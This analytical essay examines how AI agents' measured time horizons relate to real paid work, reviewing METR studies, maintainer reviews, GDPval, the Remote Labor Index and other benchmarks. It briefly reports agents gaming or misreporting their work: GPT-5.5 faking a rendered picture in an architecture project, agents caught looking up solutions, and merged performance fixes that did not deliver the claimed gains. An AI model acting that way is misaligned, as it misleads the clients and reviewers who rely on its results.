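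| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02, 0, 0 |

Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer did this in five minutes, but a contractor took 93, presumably because an outsider must first find out what each file does. None of the models' 31 attempts was acceptable. GPT-4o averaged 0.02, which corresponds to a single score of 0.25 in 12 runs.

The description of issue 8 was one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." The contractor spent 113 minutes on it and still produced code that needed changes. METR reports that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The lower figure comes from this unfinished attempt, so it is probably too low.

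Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools and techniques in the code. The models had that knowledge but had trouble with the wider knowledge of the codebase that the work required.

### Why contractors' times predict agents' success better

METR's curve can show which group's times fit the models' results better. The predictions below use the original paper's horizons for the three models (9, 29 and 39 minutes), a slope of 0.6, and the four tasks that both groups attempted.

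| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractors' times come much closer for all three models. One reason is that METR built the curve from the times of people who were new to each task. Agents are also new to the project, so like contractors they have to find the relevant files and learn the local conventions before they can change anything. A maintainer can make a fix in five minutes because they have already spent months learning the project, and the five minutes don't include that time.

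Four tasks from one repository can't establish the size of the effect. Each contractor time appears to come from a single attempt, one of them on a slightly different version of the task. Running a model five times on one task reveals little about other tasks. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the models' results are consistent with the contractors' times.

A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean two hours of an experienced employee's work, and METR advises against reading it that way. A job that takes a maintainer one hour might take a contractor 5 to 18 hours, and the contractor's time is the one to compare with an agent's horizon. Taken at face value, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon covers jobs that take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

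METR's baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so an ordinary employee might take longer than they do on work that requires no project knowledge.

Reviewing an agent's work takes time too. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempt, though less for easy issues. For a five-minute fix, review could use up much of the time saved even when the agent succeeds.

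### Whether the penalty shrinks on longer tasks

A penalty of 5 to 18 times is probably too large for long tasks. On a five-minute fix, a maintainer's months of project knowledge save the hour that a newcomer would spend looking around. On a project that takes a maintainer a month, a newcomer learns along the way and might need two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field, but is unlikely to need 18. If time horizons double every seven months, a twofold penalty delays agents' ability to do such a project by seven months, and a penalty of 5 to 18 times delays it by 16 to 29 months.

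Kwa and colleagues note that new employees start to be productive after about a month, and suggest that an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a project in the same way.

Even if this is right, the full penalty may apply to tasks of minutes or a few hours, where a newcomer has little time to benefit from what they learn. It is unclear how long a task must be before newcomers start to catch up. Finding out would require timing both groups on tasks of many lengths.

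Limited evidence suggests that the penalty for being new to the code shrinks as tasks get longer. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, attempted six problems from SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume some familiarity with the code. On four problems in the under-15-minute category, the contractors averaged 33 minutes, over eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned as typical for that category. On two problems in the one-to-four-hour category, they averaged 132 minutes, only 10% more than the assigned 120.

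If this pattern holds, a horizon measured in employees' time would be shorter than METR's but would grow faster. As an agent progresses from the easier problems to the harder ones, its horizon doubles twice when measured in contractors' time, from 33 to 132 minutes, and almost five times when measured in the time of someone who knows the code, from 3.9 to 120 minutes. But the pattern is based on only six problems, and the 3.9 minutes is just the geometric midpoint of a range from 1 to 15 minutes.

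### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

Human grading is one of the messiness factors, but no task in METR's suite has it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with holistic scoring on the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers from 20 minutes to four hours, and 1.3 hours on average.

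For each issue, the agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review and either merge or send back. METR scored the pull request automatically by running the tests a human developer had written for the same issue, which the agent had not seen. For holistic scoring, METR's staff judged whether the project could merge the pull request without substantial extra work.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's curve predicts that a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 44% of the time on tasks of this average length, so by automatic scoring the issues were about as hard as METR's own tasks. But the staff reviewed 15 pull requests, including four that had passed every test, and found none ready to merge.

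| Problem found in review | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these five problems. If an agent avoided each problem 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would still avoid all five on only 59% of tasks. Passing the tests made little difference to the last four problems.

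Missing context is not an obvious explanation. These projects discuss their work in public, and METR read every issue and judged that an outsider could solve it. The agent could have looked up the projects' standards for tests and documentation.

Most of the faults were repairable. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each pull request that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. Such repairs may help explain why experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in an earlier METR trial.

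The study is small. If 18% of the agent's pull requests were acceptable, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in twenty. The reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, both projects have unusually high standards, and METR used only a basic agent.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They did not know which pull requests came from AI. For each one they either accepted the code or requested changes and gave their main reason.

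Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The results were similar when METR counted a pull request as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

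Some rejected code did not fix the problem or broke something else, and some worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The acceptance rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but much more of the rejected code passed the tests and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

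METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because all four of the test-passing pull requests from 2025 had that fault. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, which put them at a disadvantage to developers, who usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

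Automatic scoring can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Such rejections were rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed pull requests that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

### The gap as a shorter horizon

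METR also fitted its time-horizon curve to both kinds of result, using SWE-bench Verified's own time estimates.

| Model | Horizon by automatic scoring | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Sonnet 4.5, human review shortened the horizon by a factor of six or seven. METR is confident that automatic scoring makes horizons on this benchmark much too long, but the factor is uncertain. It ranges from 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 for GPT-5, and nearly all the problems fall into three categories of length. METR also doesn't say whether the horizons based on maintainers' reviews account for maintainers rejecting a third of the human code. If they don't, those horizons are too short.

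Multiplying this factor by the context penalty would count at least part of that penalty twice, because the eight minutes in the table already refer to the time of someone familiar with the code. Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two hours on METR's suite. Dividing that by 7 for human review and again by 5 to 18 for context would give one to three and a half minutes.

### Whether newer models are closing the gap

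The five models in METR's study, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, show no sign that the gap is closing. Scores on the benchmark's tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates (standard error 5.5), which is only weak evidence that the gap is widening. Without GPT-5, the one model that did not set a record, the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap appears to have narrowed on scikit-learn, but it widened on Sphinx and pytest.

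The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data, that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. The post compares how well different lines predict a model's acceptance rate from those of the other models. A flat line had a smaller error (0.0100) than METR's rising one (0.0129).

With so few models, this shows only that the data cannot establish a rising trend. A modest improvement would be easy to miss, especially since the sample mixes flagship and mid-sized models from two companies. As commenters on the post noted, the sample also ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear step forward.

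Evidence on newer models comes mainly from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the conditions for merging. Tests and a language model check each solution against these conditions. A solution scores zero if it has any fault for which a maintainer would refuse the code.

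Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task, it had to route every warning message in a program through a new function. For multi-line messages, it used the function only for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but the maintainer's conditions ruled out this approach because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of these messages.

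An acceptable solution can still lose points for minor faults, so the share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as the score. Opus 4.8 therefore met the essential conditions in at least half its attempts across the full set. This doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed, because Lu and colleagues report no tests-only score for the same tasks. Calculating a time horizon would also require human task times. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also gives zero to agents caught looking up solutions online.

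METR reported in February 2026 that newer models probably speed developers up, unlike those in its earlier trial. It could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many developers now run several agents at once. Agents can save time without producing code that is ready to merge, so a speedup is only indirect evidence about the gap.

### When projects really merge agents' code

The difference between agents and people looks smaller in actual projects. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) finds that projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests meant to make programs faster, compared with 65% of people's. Developers may give agents the more suitable jobs and correct their code before or during review, neither of which could happen in METR's study. Some developers may also review agents' code very lightly. The median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' merged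 pull requests, compared with more than two and a half hours for people's.

Accepted code does not always do what its author claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged performance fixes by agents. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that the old code also passed, so those tests could not show an improvement.

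Agents' code also needs later fixes somewhat more often than human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and finds that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. The agent that made the original pull request also made about 70% of these fixes. When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed fixes looked almost the same as the others, so a reviewer would have had little chance of picking them out.

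## Which measured tasks resemble paid work

Few of the tasks used to estimate published time horizons are jobs that somebody ordered and paid for. The table compares the measured domains on some easily checked features of paid work.

| Domain | Does anyone pay for such tasks? | Instructions and grading | Tools | Knowledge assumed | Horizon data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR software suite | Similar work, but mostly written as tests | Complete instructions, a program grades | Command line and code | Professional skill only | Best |
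| SWE-bench Verified | Real repairs to open-source projects | A report of the fault, tests grade | Code | Some familiarity with the project | Fair, human times too short |
| Contest mathematics and programming, science questions | No | One right answer or a set of tests | None, or code | Subject knowledge only | Fair as a group |
| Cybersecurity | Similar work | Usually a hidden text to find | Command line | Professional skill only | Fair |
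| Computer use | Small parts of office work | A script checks the final state | Desktop programs and websites | Little | Weak |
| Driving | Yes, but the data come from volunteers | Failure if the driver takes over | A car | Roads and traffic rules | Weak |
| Video questions | Rarely | Multiple choice | A video | None | No usable horizon |
| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer) | Yes | A client's request, tests grade | Code | The existing program | None |
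| Issues from METR's own code | Yes | Often one sentence, maintainers grade | Code | A great deal | None, only six tasks |

The domains with the best horizon data are mostly the tidiest, because measuring a horizon requires timing people who are new to the task and scoring many attempts by each agent. Both are easy only if the task is self-contained and a program can grade it. Although the tasks in the last two rows are the closest to paid work, SWE-Lancer has prices but no human times, and METR's six tasks are too few to fit a curve.

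The table also covers a narrow range of occupations. No row covers most of what managers or nurses do, and the closest task to management is in SWE-Lancer, where agents choose between technical proposals. Long horizons in mathematics and software therefore provide little evidence about most paid work. Some researchers have instead started with jobs and turned them into tests.

### Six thousand tasks from a US list of occupations

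Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech ran the broadest of these studies. The figures here come from its July 2026 version. The study starts from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,786 job tasks. GPT-4 classified 62.6% of them as tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For each task in that group, GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

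Mertens and colleagues recruited US workers through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. Each worker had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Workers first confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated answers from five models from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it was also as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better. The researchers rejected and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of problems such as failed attention checks and implausible task times. They ended up with 60,845 ratings.

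The workers estimated how long each example would take, and nobody was timed doing the tasks. They made nearly all the estimates after reading the models' answers, which could have made the tasks look quicker than they are. However, the slope hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues used estimates made beforehand. Half the estimates were below 2.75 hours, but a tenth were above 25 hours, which raised the mean to 10.6 hours.

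Across all models, 60% of the answers were acceptable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Making a task ten times as long lowers the predicted rate of acceptable answers by only 6.6 percentage points from the overall 60%. The table shows some of the 22 job families, with slopes converted to METR's scale, which is per doubling of task length.

| Job family | Acceptable answers | Average human time | Slope (β) |
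|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | 0.12 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 0.09 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 0.08 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 0.04 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 0.02, not clearly above zero |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | Not clearly different from zero |
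| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | Not clearly different from zero |

Personal care has the steepest slope of the 22 families, but its slope is less than half the 0.25 that METR requires for a meaningful horizon. In half of the families, the data do not show that task length matters.

### Gradual gains on short and long tasks alike

The best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. According to the fitted curve, the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, or 8 to 10 percentage points a year over this period. Success rates improved about equally on short and long tasks, and the slope of success against task length was almost the same for the leading models of 2025 as for those of 2023 and 2024.

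Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), by contrast, did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine smaller pieces of work, which size alone does not provide.

They call this pattern a "rising tide", in contrast to a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding. At the pace METR has measured on software tasks since 2024, success on tasks of a given length can climb from 10% to 90% in less than two years. At the pace of the job tasks, the same climb would take almost 11 years. Models already succeed at well over half of the job tasks, so the slower pace does not mean that AI's effect on these jobs is small.

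Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will give acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97% of the time. They regard this as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace despite the rising cost of computing power. The projection also extrapolates more than four years ahead from a trend observed for little more than one year.

The results do not support a useful time horizon. For the best models of August 2025, the fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate on tasks of about 1,300 hours, nearly eight months of full-time work, and an 80% success rate on tasks of about two and a half minutes. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of three and a half hours on software tasks. The 1,300-hour estimate is far outside the range of the data, and it is unstable because the curve's slope is so weak that a small change in it would move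 the estimate a lot. The doubling time of 2.7 months is unreliable for the same reason.

### What a text-only test leaves out

Mertens and colleagues excluded more than a third of O*NET's tasks at the start, including most physical work. They kept only the tasks in a nurse's job, for example, that a written answer can deal with. Many jobs combine such tasks with work that a language model cannot do, so an employer might reorganise a job around AI instead of abolishing it.

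The remaining tasks also leave out some of the original work. The models could not open files, use office software or ask a colleague a question, and the researchers told them to answer in at most 700 words. The average management task supposedly takes a person 16.8 hours, but a person probably wouldn't need two working days to write 700 words from a 150-word description. Much of that time presumably goes into finding the information and discussing it with others, which the models did not have to do.

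The word limit may have hurt long tasks most, which would make the slope look steeper than it is. Mertens and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words. Having only short texts as answers is probably a larger problem, and it would make the slope look too shallow. A two-day task may then require hardly more steps from the model than a two-hour one, so success would hardly fall with length.

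In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, the study's lead author, Matthias Mertens, warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today. In a real workplace, information may be incomplete or hard to connect to an AI system, or regulations may restrict its use.

### GDPval: documents compared with an expert's

In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, models receive files and must produce finished documents. The benchmark covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a quote for a client. It uses a spreadsheet of prices and must find international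 standards on the web.

The paper gives the average human time per task as seven hours in the main text, 8.6 hours in a table for the full set, and 9.5 hours in a table for the 220 public tasks. Half of the public tasks take no more than five hours. The task writers estimated these times, and other experts in the occupation checked them.

Another expert then compares the AI's document with the human one without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original study, at 47.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). Newer models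 have probably scored higher.

GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied an expert's, not the share of the work it can do. Two equally good professionals who tied as often as GPT-5.2 Pro did, in 14% of comparisons, would each score 57%. In the graders' judgment, the model therefore did better than parity with the experts on these tasks. But a winning document can still contain an error that a client would not accept, and a losing one can still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing documents, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. They judged about 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis.

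Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result and redoing the task if it is not good enough. If M is the model's time, R the time for the check, H the human task time and w the model's win rate, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and a professional took 404, so the model was about 90 times as fast. But a professional who uses the model also spends 109 minutes reviewing its output, and then does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected total is 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With these times, a model saves no time unless its win rate exceeds about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so it would have slowed the professional down.

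GDPval comes closer than the MIT study to supporting a time-horizon estimate. Models did best on tasks of less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But Patwardhan and colleagues did not fit a curve. Its 50% point would be the task length at which experts prefer the AI's work as often as a human's, whereas a time horizon is usually the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. They describe the win rate of OpenAI's models as rising roughly linearly over time and do not report a doubling time.

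### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients bought

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses work that freelancers had already done for money. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the marketplace Upwork, and added some work that they had found online or commissioned. Each of the 240 projects consists of the instructions, the input files and the finished human work. The freelancers reported a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and an average price of $633.

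The projects are mostly visual or audio work. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another, arranging "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, took 30 hours.

Three people judge by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. But only 2.5% of projects pass, and two judges who passed projects at random at that rate would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the judges recognise a good project.

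The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Poor quality was the most common reason for failure, in 45.6% of failed projects, followed by incomplete work, such as shortened videos or missing files, in 35.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 now leads Scale AI's leaderboard with 15.8%, but the leaderboard doesn't include any newer models.

Some of that sixfold increase comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project and little suitable software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the latest tests, in which agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each result until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models,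 because Fable 5 costs more per token. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%.

The Center for AI Safety tried to fit a time horizon and concluded that the data do not support one. Success stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but too hard for current models, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%), but that is enough to limit how steeply its success could vary with human time. The uncertainty in the slope is roughly 0.18 in either direction, which rules out a slope of 0.6 but not one of 0.1. Without a time horizon, a doubling time can't be calculated either, however fast the success rate rises.

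### How 74% and 4% can both be right

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Longer tasks explain only a small part of the gap. The median Remote Labor Index project takes 2.3 times as long as the median public GDPval task. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, that difference would lower a score of 74% to 58%.

Results on APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor, are further evidence that task length does not explain the differences in scores between these tests. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours on average. They are much shorter than GDPval's tasks, yet Brand and Burnham report a best score of only 30% for the same month.

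| | MIT study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | GPT-5, from O*NET descriptions | Experts, based on their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects | Experts, with revisions to make them harder for models |
| Average human time | 10.6 hours | 7 to 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours | 2 hours |
| Source of human time | Workers' estimates | Experts' estimates, with review | Freelancers' reports | Experts who did some of the tasks |
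| Product | Short text | Mostly office documents | Mostly images, video, audio and 3D models | Mostly text |
| What counts as success | A worker thinks a manager would accept it | An expert finds it at least as good as the human version | Judges think a client would accept it, and it matches the human version | A model checks it against a list of facts |
| Best score | Just over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (late 2025) | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 30% (February 2026) |
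| Success on longer tasks | Slightly lower | Lower | No lower | Not reported |

The kind of product an agent has to make matters most. Language models are far better at writing reports than at editing video or building 3D models, and the Remote Labor Index consists largely of video, 3D and similar work. This work also requires agents to operate graphics programs made for people, and their horizons for computer use are much shorter than for software tasks. In an architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 avoided this difficulty by using an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model it submitted was crude and had no surface textures.

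The Remote Labor Index also has a stricter standard for success than GDPval. A GDPval task usually asks for a single file, and an expert only has to prefer it to another one. A Remote Labor Index project requires a whole package that is good enough to sell, so it can fail because one file is missing or a house changes shape between two pictures.

Neither benchmark represents all digital work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to clients and anything that their judges could not inspect in a web browser, including back-end development (programming the parts of a website that users do not see). Agents are good at programming, so including more of it would probably have raised the score. GDPval leaves out work that relies on unwritten knowledge or special software, which would probably have lowered its score. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard, another set of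 office jobs, gives a result between the two. Its best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the 122 public tasks, which come from 55 sub-industries.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

In all three studies that report results by task length, AI can do some tasks that take people days, and in two of them the results hardly depend on length. Mertens and colleagues calculate a slope of 0.08 for the job tasks and 0.33 for METR's data. METR's own average of 0.6 comes from fitting each agent separately. The difference between 0.08 and 0.33 could come from the tasks, the grading or the figures for how long people take.

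METR's curve is steeper than the MIT study's, but the very short tasks in METR's suite explain little of the difference. Those tasks take a few seconds and almost every model can do them, while the MIT study has nothing so simple. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 0.33 to 0.30. Mixing different models together doesn't explain the MIT study's flatter curve either, since nearly all the models in that study have flat curves individually.

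Errors in the human times are a more plausible explanation for the difference between the two slopes. If many tasks that workers estimate at ten hours really take two, and many they estimate at two really take ten, long and short tasks will look more alike than they are. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs, which they consider implausible. But they added the simulated errors to the workers' estimates, treating those estimates as exact. The estimates must already contain errors, so the true times vary less than the recorded ones. A rough calculation that allows for this suggests that a typical error of about a factor of 2.4 would be enough.

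People who never did the task could plausibly make errors that large. The accuracy METR claims for its own staff's estimates corresponds to a typical error of about 2.1. Errors of that size in the MIT study would cut the measured slope roughly in half.

Inconsistent grading has a similar effect. Suppose a model really succeeds at 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, but graders misjudge one answer in five, regardless of task length. The measured rates would be 74% and 38%, and the slope would be half its true value. This much disagreement is normal for open-ended work. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about what one would expect if each were wrong 18% of the time.

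Two halvings would reduce a slope of 0.33 to 0.08, so measurement errors alone could in principle explain the whole difference, provided they were independent of each other and of task length. But workers who passed every attention check gave almost exactly the same slope as those who failed one. If careless ratings had flattened the curve, the careful workers' curve should be steeper. Disagreement among careful workers could still have flattened both curves.

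Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is the more important cause. They show how it could work with a model in which a task of length T requires N critical steps, each depending on the last:

N = N₀T^γ

The exponent γ is how quickly the number of steps grows with task length. If γ is 1, a task that takes twice as long has twice as many steps, and if γ is 0, it has the same number. An AI succeeds if it completes all N steps before its first fatal mistake. The slope then equals γ divided by σ, which measures how much the number of steps an AI can manage varies by chance. A flat slope can therefore mean that longer tasks have few extra steps that depend on each other, or that success is very erratic. Inconsistent grading would have much the same effect.

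The tasks in the two studies differ mainly in the form of the work. METR's agents have to produce a working program, in which one early mistake can ruin everything that follows, while the models in the MIT study had to write a short text about the problem, which may still be acceptable if one paragraph is weak. The subject of the tasks cannot be the main difference, since the computer and mathematical tasks in the MIT study have a slope of only 0.09.

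The Remote Labor Index supports this explanation up to a point. Its human times come from people who had done the work, and AI's success rate still does not fall with project length. But its projects vary so much that a decline within one kind, such as animation, could easily be hidden in the overall result. GDPval's win rates do fall with length, so length can matter outside software. The flat slope in the MIT study therefore probably reflects both undemanding output and imprecise measurement, and it is weak evidence that AI will do long projects in these occupations almost as well as short ones.

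Applying the MIT study's method to METR's tasks would directly test whether the method explains the difference in slope. Programmers would estimate how long the tasks take and judge written solutions by eye. If the slope fell from 0.33 to near 0.08, the method would be responsible. Another test would be to time workers on a few hundred of the O*NET examples.

### How realistic a test has to be

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents rise. But they argue that even perfect scores would not show that AI can take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. In their view, workers would hand more of the execution to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as many programmers already do with coding agents.

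None of the three benchmarks lets a client change the request or a manager comment on a draft. The tasks also leave out a company's policies and strategy, and the task writers removed private data, which may have made the files simpler than real ones. APEX-Agents is meant to reproduce some of the disorder of an office. Its folders contain duplicate files and half-finished work from unrelated projects, and the agent has to find what it needs. This may be one reason its scores are lower than GDPval's, though its task writers also deliberately made the tasks harder for models.

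To test the effect of missing information, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. Precise instructions therefore raise the scores, but the experiment didn't measure how well a professional would have done with the same short request. Some of the drop might affect any newcomer, since METR's contractors also struggled with work on an unfamiliar project.

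Some paid work consists of self-contained tasks. A freelancer who designs a logo for a stranger often has little more than a written brief, so the Remote Labor Index reproduces that kind of work fairly well. The index is a poorer model of an employee's job, in which the same person handles many connected tasks over months.

Realistic tasks are also expensive to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files in real programs and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a judge like this can help to show which model is better. But a time horizon depends on the actual success rate, and an error this large would distort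 it badly. For work that a program cannot grade, researchers therefore still have to pay people to inspect every attempt, in addition to paying for people to be timed on the tasks.
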